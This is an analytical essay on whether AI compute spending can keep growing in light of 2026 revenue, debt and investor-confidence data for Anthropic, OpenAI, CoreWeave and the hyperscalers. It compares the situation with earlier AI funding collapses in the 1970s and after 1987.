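The 132% comes from Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). Anthropic's growth slowed from the second quarter to the third in dollars as well as in percentages. But growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.6 in a year, far faster than the hyperscalers' spending is growing. Growth may have slowed because customers wanted less or because Anthropic ran short of compute to sell, and we can't tell which from one quarter.

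Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Its net loss for the nine months through the third quarter was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The adjustment used no cash.

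Compute and infrastructure expenses were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than in the same nine months of 2025, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 56% of revenue. Revenue grew about 13-fold while these expenses grew 4.3-fold, so Anthropic comfortably met the affordability condition over the nine months as a whole.

Anthropic has agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $67.8 billion a year, about the same as the amount due. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its share sale, so it could meet the next year's commitments even if revenue stopped growing. The remaining $826 billion would cost $83 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, or $165 billion a year over five.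 Either figure is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it also has to pay staff and other costs.

Some of these commitments may be easier to leave than others. Anthropic's contract to rent SpaceX's Colossus data centres costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, it could leave, and SpaceX could lose a contract worth $15 billion a year within three months. A developer without an exit clause would have to keep paying and cut other spending instead.

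### Which OpenAI figure stands

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. In late September 2026, news outlets put its annualised revenue, usually one month's sales multiplied by 12, at about $70 billion. On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that it was close to $50 billion at the end of September, based on documents OpenAI had shared with investors. The Straits Times carried Reuters' account of that report, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*.

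The higher figure came from investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon, and OpenAI doesn't, so the investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue upwards, to $40 billion in August. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explained that when OpenAI later told them revenue had grown by 70%, they applied that growth to the adjusted figure. That gives $68 billion. CNBC had reported the same number, and its source said that it counted gross revenue from partnerships, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

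The corrected figure for OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion, which OpenAI gave to investors using its own method. The $68 billion figure includes money that OpenAI's partners keep, which OpenAI can't spend on compute. It is also partly guesswork, because it assumes that partners' sales grew as fast as OpenAI's own. Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026) also notes that the correction does not mean OpenAI lost $20 billion of revenue. Reuters could not verify the $50 billion figure, and it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $67.8 billion.

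### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

The research firm Gartner argued in October 2026 that planned spending on AI infrastructure will not pay for itself by the end of 2030. Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). To cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return, owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030, but Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion. It warns that owners may then have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of assets, which means recording them as worth less than they paid.

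This estimate assumes that spending grows only 17% a year, from $1 trillion to $6 trillion, so the gap does not come from projecting the current boom forward. At that rate, compute purchases would grow by a factor of only about 1.6 a year.

UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030* gives total AI revenue of $4.4 trillion by 2030, with up to 30%, or $1.3 trillion, going to data centres and chips. This is consistent with the larger figure of $3.6 trillion for data centres if $4.4 trillion is revenue for 2030 alone and $3.6 trillion is what data centres receive over several years. Their revenue would then grow about 45% a year, from roughly $0.3 trillion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2030.

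The first weakness of the estimate is its deadline. The $8.5 trillion is only 13% more than the $7.5 trillion that Gartner expects companies to spend from 2025 to 2030, so Gartner seems to require that nearly everything they buy by the end of 2030 has paid for itself by then. A chip installed in December 2030 can't do that. If each dollar instead has to bring in 28 cents a year for five years, starting the year after purchase, owners need about $4 trillion by the end of 2030. If a third of the money goes into buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, they need about $3.3 trillion. (Microsoft put about a third of its capital spending into longer-lived assets until last quarter, when the share fell to a quarter.)

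Gartner's $3.6 trillion is close to both totals, although owners would also have to pay for electricity, staff and repairs. Most of the gap is therefore a matter of timing. Gartner thinks the 12% return could come at the end of 2032 at the earliest. But even if all assets lasted five years, the yearly bill would grow from $1.6 trillion in 2030 to $1.9 trillion in 2031, when owners would be paying for the large purchases of 2030. Their revenue in 2030 would be about $1.3 trillion.

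The second weakness is the share of AI revenue that reaches data centres. Anthropic spends 56% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure, almost twice Gartner's 30%. If half of all AI revenue reached data centres, their owners would receive $6 trillion instead of $3.6 trillion. The actual average is probably below Anthropic's, because Gartner also counts software in which the AI model is a small part of the cost.

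Gartner's revenue forecasts also look low. It expects customers to spend $66 billion in 2027 on renting computing infrastructure designed for AI. Anthropic alone has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the 12 months to September 2027. Some of that may fall outside Gartner's category, but one customer's commitments should not come close to the whole market's spending. In July Gartner (2026) forecast that the market for AI platforms and models would grow 63% this year. Gartner also raised its forecast for 2030 spending on data-centre systems from $1.36 trillion to $2.16 trillion in a single quarterly update, according to Software Strategies Blog (2026).

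John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, claims in Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy* that the industry already has "more compute capacity than we have demand". The hyperscalers report more demand than capacity, and Alphabet is renting capacity from other companies. Both accounts could be partly right, because Lovelock also said that AI companies give away a lot of computing in free products. Demand can exceed capacity at today's prices but be lower than capacity at prices that cover the full cost.

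Gartner's warning is most convincing for neoclouds. The firm expects more than 80% of them to lose their independence by 2030. They have no advertising or software business to fund them through a delay of two or more years, while the hyperscalers could plausibly keep investing through one.

### Whether each gain can pay for the next

One argument against an early limit is how fast AI companies' revenue has grown relative to their own forecasts. In October 2025 Anthropic was planning for annualised revenue of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion at best, according to a Reuters report relayed by Inc. Russia (2025). Its third-quarter revenue, annualised, was more than two and a half times that best case. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI розраховує збільшити виручку від передплат майже вдвічі, до $10 млрд* (2025) reported that OpenAI had about $10 billion of annual recurring revenue in June 2025 and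 a target of $125 billion for 2029. OpenAI's revenue has since grown about fivefold, and would reach the target if it grew about 36% a year for three years.

Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος made a similar case for the hyperscalers in August. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet were reporting faster cloud growth and higher operating margins despite their heavy investment. Amazon told investors that servers and networking equipment pay for themselves in about three years, while data centres take longer to build but last more than thirty years. On this view, a company that pays for long-lived buildings up front should be expected to have negative free cash flow, which will recover once spending growth slows.

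The stronger claim is that each improvement in AI earns enough to pay for the next. This depends on how much revenue extra compute brings in. Suppose revenue grows in proportion to compute raised to some power k. If spending grows by a factor of s each year and price-performance by 1.4, compute grows by 1.4s and revenue by (1.4s)ᵏ. For k below 1, revenue keeps up with spending as long as

s ≤ 1.4^(k ÷ (1 − k)).

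If k is ½, doubling compute raises revenue by 41%, and spending can grow 40% a year. If k is ⅔, doubling compute raises revenue by 59%, and spending can grow 96% a year, faster than the hyperscalers' 77%. If k is 1 or more, revenue never limits growth in spending. Better algorithms also raise the limit on spending growth, because they can increase revenue without increasing spending on compute.

Anthropic's figures for the first nine months imply a k well above 1, since revenue grew three times as much as compute expenses. But much of that revenue growth came from companies that had barely used its products before. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, and Anthropic can't keep multiplying that number by twelve. The operating loss in the third quarter is an early sign that costs can catch up with revenue. The logarithmic rule for capabilities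 does not determine whether k is above or below 1, because a small technical improvement can be worth a lot if it lets a system do a whole job instead of most of one.

The condition also allows companies to spend against expected revenue, which can fall more easily than sales. The financial data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Reaching that from the third-quarter rate would take growth of 50% to 60% a year. If investors came to expect 30% instead, their forecast for 2030 would fall to about $190 billion. That would roughly halve the revenue available to justify new data centres, even if no customers had left.

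## How investors' confidence could fail before revenue does

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, took in 168% more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026). But investors sold its bonds so heavily that autumn that they were yielding 16% a year by early December. Lenders had become much less willing to finance CoreWeave's expansion even though customers wanted more of its computing power.

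The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) warns of sharp cuts in scaling if revenue disappoints. Spending could also fall before revenue does, because builders rely on forecasts, chip purchases depend on growth, borrowers have to keep returning to lenders, and many of the companies involved finance one another. The strain that began in October 2026 gives some evidence on each of these points.

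### Building for expected revenue

A company has to size a new data centre for the demand it expects when the site opens, about two years later. Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity, all in use, and expects demand to grow 50% a year. It will need 225 units in two years, so it must build 125. If it lowers its forecast to 25% a year, it will need only 156, so it builds 56 and cuts its construction programme by 55%, even though no customer has left and demand is still growing. The company can make that cut as soon as it lowers its forecast, and lenders can force it by lowering theirs.

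Investors reacted quickly to a report that OpenAI was missing a revenue target. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, little changed from two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. South Korea's main share index had opened 1.8% higher on 4 December, but fell after the report and closed 5% lower, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI's seven-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns* (2026). The memory makers Samsung and SK hynix lost more than 6%. OpenAI's revenue had stalled rather than fallen, but the company plans to spend about $750 billion on computing power through 2030. Over four years that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its present revenue.

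The miss is weaker evidence about demand for AI as a whole. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, a Bloomberg story, attributed much of the stall to a sluggish debut for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, and also described fierce competition with Anthropic, with both companies cutting some prices. If customers moved from one to the other, total demand for compute may have barely changed. OpenAI also has time to recover, since it says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

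Investors had already become more cautious about OpenAI before the report. The company first sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, and is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had secured $11 billion at the lower valuation by 7 November, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). OpenAI has also postponed its IPO until at least 2027, though this is harder to interpret because a company can have many reasons to wait. Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

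Share prices across the technology sector suggest that investors had begun to doubt profit forecasts that analysts were still raising. In late November, technology shares worldwide traded at less than 13 times the profits that analysts expected, 劉 reported in the Chinese-language *World Journal*. This was half the ratio in January and the lowest since 2012. Yet the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, was up about 7% on the year at the end of November. If technology shares elsewhere did about as well, the ratio halved mainly because analysts had roughly doubled their forecasts and share prices had not risen to match.

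### Why chip purchases can fall while use rises

Even with accurate forecasts, chip purchases can fall much faster than demand. In any year,

purchases = stock of chips at the start × (growth of the stock + share that wears out).

Suppose a company owns 200 units of chips and a fifth of them wear out each year. To reach 300 units by the end of the year, it has to replace 40 and add 100, so it buys 140. To stay at 300 the next year, it only has to replace 60. Its purchases fall by 57% even though all 300 units are in use.

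Purchases can fall even while the company is still growing. If it expands from 300 to 375 units in the second year, it buys 135, slightly fewer than before. To buy more chips than it did the year before, it has to enlarge its stock by more than 27%. Economists call this effect the accelerator. Measured in dollars, the effect is stronger when chips get cheaper. If the company stops expanding and price-performance rises 1.4-fold, the 60 replacements cost as much as 43 units did a year earlier, and spending falls by 69%.

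AI companies are especially exposed because little of what they buy replaces old equipment. Fitzgerald calculated that the four largest hyperscalers spent 84% as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024. That puts their 2024 spending at about $250 billion, and their plans for 2026 imply that it has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year since. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. If spending had grown at that rate for six years, replacing the oldest servers would take about 4% of this year's budget. Even if the true share is several times larger, the hyperscalers could cut most of their spending and keep all their existing machines running.

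No such fall in purchases has happened yet. On 17 November Nvidia reported better earnings than analysts expected, and its shares fell 2.9% the next day. But November's losses are what we would expect if investors feared a fall in purchases. It would hurt chipmakers more than cloud companies, because chipmakers earn money from selling new chips, while cloud companies earn it from all the chips they run. By late November the memory maker Sandisk had lost nearly half its value, and Nvidia, Marvell and Micron had each lost more than a quarter. Amazon and Meta were roughly flat, and Alphabet was down 2.4%.

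Forced selling could also explain much of this. According to 劉, hedge funds had bought many of the same chip and neocloud shares with borrowed money and had to sell when prices dropped. These shares had also risen most earlier in the year, so they had further to fall.

### Borrowing again at a higher price

When investors sell a company's fixed-rate bond, the company pays more interest only once it replaces the bond or borrows for its next site. A neocloud usually has to do both, because it spends far more than it earns. *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*, a New York Times story from October carried by The Business Times, describes how CoreWeave rents data-centre space for 15 years or more, fills it with chips, and rents out the computing capacity for shorter periods to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If those customers leave, CoreWeave still owes the rent on the space.

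A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at today's price if the company repays in full, so it rises as the price falls. CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). On 1 December, its bonds due in 2031 cost 79 cents per dollar of debt. The table compares them with other bonds, using one provider's prices as reported in *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* on the German investor site Aktiencheck.

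| Borrower | Interest rate and year due | Price per dollar of debt | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 9.75%, 2031 | 79.0 cents | 16.2% |
| Oracle | 5.20%, 2035 | 78.9 cents | 8.7% |
| Broadcom | 5.20%, 2035 | 91.9 cents | 6.4% |
| Nvidia | 4.50%, 2031 | 95.6 cents | 5.6% |
| Amazon | 4.25%, 2031 | 95.4 cents | 5.5% |

A bond can trade below 80 cents on the dollar without investors expecting a default. Oracle's bond costs almost the same as CoreWeave's but yields about half as much, because it pays a lower fixed rate and matures later. Oracle and Broadcom are easier to compare because their bonds pay the same rate and mature in the same year. Investors want 2.2 percentage points more a year from Oracle than from Broadcom.

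Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 11.7% of the insured amount a year. On the usual assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, this implies a 19% chance of default each year, or a little over 60% across five years. The New York Times gave a similar figure in October. These numbers overstate the chance of default that investors expect, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking the risk.

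CoreWeave's accounts show why refinancing worries its lenders. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September. Its third-quarter interest costs were $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million. If it had to pay 16% on all its debt, it would owe $7.5 billion a year in interest, half its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its costs could rise that far only gradually, as loans come due, and many of its loans have lower rates because they are secured by particular chips.

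Expensive debt has so far changed where CoreWeave gets its money more than how much it builds. Its finance chief said on 10 November that, at current yields, the parent company would sell no more unsecured bonds, which give holders no claim on particular assets, through 2027. CoreWeave expected instead to collect about $9 billion from customers in advance over the following three months. It still planned capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026, up from a low end of $35 billion in its earlier range.

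Lenders were still willing to finance CoreWeave's chips when a financially strong customer had contracted to use them. In early December, CoreWeave arranged a six-year, $4.35 billion loan for chips that serve a contract with Meta, so lenders were judging Meta's ability to pay. Investors offered more than $10 billion, and the interest rate was about 3 percentage points above the reference rate, slightly lower than first discussed. The next day, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2031 yielded nearly 18% at times, according to a companion article also titled *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. Lenders were judging CoreWeave's own ability to pay on those bonds.

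Construction delays can also cause refinancing trouble. Oracle borrowed $38 billion in 2025 for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin, and planned to use profits from Wisconsin to help repay the Texas debt. It expected the Wisconsin site to open by 2028, but state regulators have since pushed back their timetable for approving the power grid there. The research firm Aterio thinks the site is now unlikely to open before 2029, a year before the debt comes due. Some of the debt has traded at about 90 cents on the dollar or less. An Oracle project in New Mexico also lacks permits for enough power, and some of its $18 billion of debt has sold for about 80 cents on the dollar.

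The hyperscalers have had much less trouble borrowing. The New York Times reported that investors had demanded only modestly more interest from companies such as Meta and Alphabet on recent deals. Over three months, the gap between the yields on Oracle's debt and government bonds widened by 1.78 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for four large cloud rivals. AI companies sold $67 billion of bonds in five deals from 29 October to about 7 November, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026), also on Aktiencheck.

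Even so, the hyperscalers now depend more on lenders than they did a year ago. In the third quarter, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta over the previous twelve months was $62 billion, down from $151 billion a quarter earlier. Another fall of that size would make it negative by the end of the year. Finance.ua reported that Meta's quarterly free cash flow was negative for the first time since the company went public in 2012. In a J.P. Morgan scenario from August, the hyperscalers, including Oracle, sell about $2.1 trillion of highly rated bonds by 2030, nearly ten times what they had sold in 2026 up to that month. If their borrowing grows that much, modest increases in borrowing costs will affect them more.

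Earlier trouble in this market passed within months. Stan's *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (2026) reports that a company building a data centre for CoreWeave paid about 10% on its bonds in November 2025 and could borrow at 7% by June 2026. The present strain is more severe, since CoreWeave's own bonds yield far more than 10%, but high yields alone don't show that AI companies have permanently lost access to debt.

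### Money that circulates

Many companies in the AI industry are one another's suppliers, customers, lenders and shareholders, an arrangement called circular financing. In the simplest case, a chipmaker buys shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on chips. Investors take the chipmaker's higher sales as a sign of demand and bid up its shares, which makes it easier for the chipmaker to finance the next customer.

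The same process can run in reverse. If investors lose faith in the developer, the chipmaker's stake loses value and its expected sales fall. The chipmaker then has less reason to finance other customers, and they buy fewer chips. A company may seem to have several independent sources of money when they all depend on the same forecast.

SoftBank is one link in such a chain. The Japanese investment company raised $11 billion of debt in late September at nearly 10% interest, then completed another $30 billion investment in OpenAI on 1 October. OpenAI has contracts worth about $22 billion with CoreWeave, which buys its chips from Nvidia. The yearly cost of insuring $1 million of SoftBank's debt rose from less than $27,000 at the start of 2026 to more than $40,000 in October. On 4 December the report about OpenAI's revenue sent SoftBank's shares down by as much as 10% and CoreWeave's by about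 8%.

Borrowers can also get support from their suppliers. Finance.ua, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Meta planned to sell $95 billion of securities with backing from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. CoreWeave's customers, by contrast, are in effect lending to it through $9 billion of advance payments. An advance payment is still better evidence of demand than a share purchase by a supplier, because a customer who pays early presumably intends to use the computing power.

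These connections spread share-price losses within hours on 4 December. Reports from this period don't show suppliers withdrawing promised money, the step that would turn a fall in share prices into a fall in chip orders. Nvidia was about to put $10 billion into Anthropic the same week its own shares were sliding.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's initial public offering in November is the strongest evidence against a general loss of funding. Anthropic planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each but sold them for $83, even though the Nasdaq-100 had dropped 4.4% over the previous week. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Anthropic and its co-founders raised $81.3 billion from the public, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares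 privately, bringing the total to $107.3 billion.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks running the sale had used their full option to buy another 147 million shares. This raised the public part to $93.5 billion and the final total to about $119.5 billion. About $2 billion of that total went to existing shareholders and the rest to Anthropic.

Part of this money, $26 billion, came from a private purchase by seven of Anthropic's own suppliers: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. Some of it will probably return to them through Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which totaled about $900.9 billion in the latest filing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. But the private purchase was only 22% of the total, and public investors supplied the rest, so circular financing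 cannot explain most of the sale.

Anthropic received about $117 billion from its IPO before fees, enough to pay for 20 months of commitments at the rate due over the next year, even without its revenue or existing cash. It keeps that money even if its share price falls. The shares closed their first day 17% above the sale price, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), but 劉 reported that they soon dropped below their listing price.

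Anthropic's successful share sale doesn't show that other developers could raise as much. In November, individual investors bought Anthropic and Nvidia while selling other shares at the fastest rate since the start of the Covid pandemic. The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion people had discussed some months earlier. Investors seem to have become choosier about AI companies, and a developer they prefer can keep expanding while others struggle to borrow.

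### Interest rates, politics and the scandal at Nvidia

Investors had reasons to sell besides doubts about AI. The Federal Reserve's main measure of consumer inflation stood at 3.8% in late November, nearly twice its target, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). The White House had announced new tariffs on 14 economies, and investors were considering whether the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates at its meeting on 9–10 December. The Democrats had also won control of both chambers of Congress, so some investors expected stricter AI regulation.

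The broad indexes suggest that these causes mattered. The Nasdaq's main index fell 2.7% in November, hardly more than the S&P 500 (2.6%) or the Dow Jones (2.2%), according to 中财网's *AI可持续疑虑重创科技股 11月成18年最差* (2026). If investors had worried only about AI, we would expect the Dow to have done noticeably better, because it contains fewer technology companies.

Higher interest rates also make it harder for AI projects to pay for themselves, though a moderate rise would affect chips only slightly and long-lived data centres more. If investors raise the return they require from 12% to 15%, equipment that lasts five years must bring in 30 cents a year for each dollar spent, up from 28. A building that lasts 20 years must bring in 16 cents, up from 13.

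CoreWeave's bond yields rose after mid-October, even though the yield on ten-year American government bonds fell by about half a percentage point between its October peak and late November. Investors must therefore have been demanding a higher return for CoreWeave's particular risks. The earlier rise in its yields, from under 10% in June, may owe more to interest rates.

Nvidia's troubles also came too late to have started the sell-off. The company announced the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November, amid a scandal over his private life. It also faced scrutiny over alleged chip smuggling. But CoreWeave's bonds were already yielding about 15% a month before the resignation, and Alphabet's shares fell 12% on 29 October, their worst day ever. Huang's unexpected return later in November set off a brief rally, but Nvidia still lost 24.5% over the month. The scandal probably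 made that loss worse, so Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of how investors' view of AI demand changed.

A strategist at the investment firm Man Group told reporters that the midterm elections and interest rates were the main drivers and Huang's departure was secondary. But she also said the central issue was AI capital spending and the outlook for the next few years. Her account doesn't fully separate the causes, because elections and interest rates affect AI shares partly by influencing that spending.

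### What has fallen so far

Falling share prices, lower capital spending and reduced training are separate events, and by 4 December there was clear evidence only of falling share prices. The Nasdaq-100 dropped about 20% from its early October peak to its low in late November. It ended November about 13% below the peak, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Investors had started buying AI shares again when the report on OpenAI's revenue came out, and futures on the index then fell 2.6%.

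Capital spending has not fallen in a comparable way. In October, the hyperscalers trimmed their combined spending plans for 2026 only slightly, and Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). SpaceX planned to increase its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. Fitzgerald thought the four largest hyperscalers would probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

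These plans are weaker evidence than they look, because the hyperscalers announced them in late October, before the worst of the fall in share prices. The companies might scale them back when they next report results, in early 2027. Investors had already punished heavy spending by late October. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results, even though its cloud business was growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years.

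Existing contracts would slow any cut in spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, as well as $152 billion of leases and other obligations. A company under pressure may also look for savings elsewhere first. Microsoft, for example, offered about 60,000 employees voluntary departure while keeping nearly all of its planned capital spending.

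No reports on the autumn's strain describe a developer cancelling or shrinking a training run for lack of money. This is only weak evidence that none did, because developers publish little about their training plans and could scale them back without telling anyone. Anthropic has little financial reason to cut training soon, given the money it has just raised. OpenAI has more reason, because its revenue has stopped growing, but with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, it can probably keep paying for training for some time.

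## What earlier funding collapses show

Earlier funding collapses offer some evidence about how soon spending cuts follow a loss of confidence and what remains afterwards. Government agencies turned against parts of AI research in the 1970s, companies and agencies did the same from 1987, and investors abandoned telecommunications after 2000. Many writers call the first two episodes "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fall sharply, though historians dispute whether the first one happened.

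### The Lighthill report and DARPA in the 1970s

In Britain the decision lay mostly with the Science Research Council, a public body and the main funder of university science. Its head approached the mathematician Sir James Lighthill in September 1971, and the Council published his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in 1973. McCarthy, one of the field's American founders, wrote in his reply, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, that the Council had wanted help deciding which requests for AI money to support. Lighthill presented the report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. The historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, cites an expenses estimate for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

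Lighthill saw real gains in factory automation and in the use of computers to study the brain, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). He dismissed the research in between, which aimed at machine intelligence for its own sake. But Agar shows that the Council had given him a preliminary steer. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further. He writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important British centre. If so, the report did less to change the funder's mind than is commonly believed.

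One of Lighthill's technical criticisms was that a "combinatorial explosion" was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". A program that searches for a mathematical proof has to choose among many possible next steps, and the number of paths multiplies with each one. If there are ten choices at every step, a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. This is a logarithmic return, like the one in today's scaling rule. In the 1970s an extra step of search was worth little to anyone, so this was a reason to stop funding the research.

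In the United States, most of the money came from DARPA, the defence research agency. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes a milder change than the usual story, told for example in Technology's Stories, in which the agency "sobered up" and began to cut when researchers failed to keep their promises. In 1969, amid opposition to the Vietnam War, Congress restricted military support for basic research to work with a direct military use. DARPA's managers started asking for interim reports and tangible results, but funding for the three main laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, did not "even diminish much". After the Lighthill report, an American panel reviewed DARPA's programme and the agency moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in particular.

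Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in these years. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year, during what is usually considered the worst of the winter. He suggests that a few elite laboratories felt the cuts most, and that their researchers later wrote the memoirs. Membership reflects interest more than budgets, so his figures can't rule out a fall in spending. But together with the National Research Council's account of the main laboratories, they make a broad American collapse hard to believe.

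Speech recognition is a better test of what happens when funding stops. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971, and its advisers set a target of recognising 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon's system came close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed beforehand how to test it. Some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency ended it without the planned second phase. It did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

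Technical work continued through that gap because IBM funded it, hoping that speech recognition would sell mainframes. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the problem at Carnegie Mellon, moved to IBM in 1975 and founded their own company, Dragon Systems, in 1982. By 1984 IBM could transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. Dragon released a general-purpose dictation program in 1997, and the National Research Council traces that program directly to the work DARPA had funded in the early 1970s.

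Machine translation fared worse. American funding largely ended after a critical official report in 1966, and IBM didn't develop its successful statistical methods until the late 1980s. The loss of funding can't explain the whole delay, since those methods also needed large collections of text and cheaper computing.

British support recovered after about a decade. In October 1982 a review of British AI research recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Roger Needham, who co-wrote the review, had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973. Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by sidelining Michie.

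### Expert systems and Lisp machines after 1987

The boom of the 1980s drew in far more private money. Companies bought software for building expert systems, which are programs that apply rules engineers have collected by interviewing specialists, for instance about how to diagnose a blood infection. They often ran this software on Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for the programming language that most AI researchers used. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. DARPA also announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly out of fear of Japanese competition, and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years.

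As early as 1984, at the field's main American conference, AI researcher Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which government programmes failed, startups closed and large companies lost interest within five years. He thought this unlikely, but much of it had happened by the end of the decade, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

Buyers left because expert systems cost too much to maintain. The best-known one configured computer orders for the manufacturer DEC, which said that this and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $200,000 each per year, they would have cost about $12 million, so the savings probably still far exceeded the cost. Few other companies could hire the specialists, whose wages had risen during the boom. DEC's early success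 was therefore poor evidence of how many other companies would adopt expert systems.

The makers of Lisp machines lost their market for a separate reason, even though some companies kept using expert systems. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun improved quickly, sold to many more customers, and could soon run the same software for much less.

Public funding stopped growing before it fell. The National Research Council gives these totals for federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing.

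| Year | Federal funding | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $106 million | not given |
| 1985 | $157 million | 49% |
| 1986 | $252 million | 60% |
| 1987 | $257 million | 2% |
| 1988 | $274 million | 7% |

A drop in growth from 60% to 2% within a year is close to a funding stop as defined earlier, although this money paid for research in general, not only compute. Laboratories that had planned for further growth would have had less money than they expected, even though total funding was at a record high.

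Jack Schwartz, the official whom many researchers blamed, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987, after most of this had happened. He thought that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming rather than to any general principle. According to the history *Strategic Computing* (Roland with Philip Shiman, 2002), he made each contractor justify its project in 15 minutes or less. He refused to extend the contracts of the two leading expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, but he did not cancel them. He gave the companies until the end of the 1990 fiscal year to finish, so even a hostile funder took three years to withdraw.

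DARPA became more cautious with its remaining projects. In March 1988 a team led by Lockheed successfully demonstrated software to assist fighter pilots. Soon afterwards DARPA ordered the team to avoid technical risk and deliver a finished product on existing computers. The team showed its final version in 1992, but no such system had entered operational use by the end of the decade.

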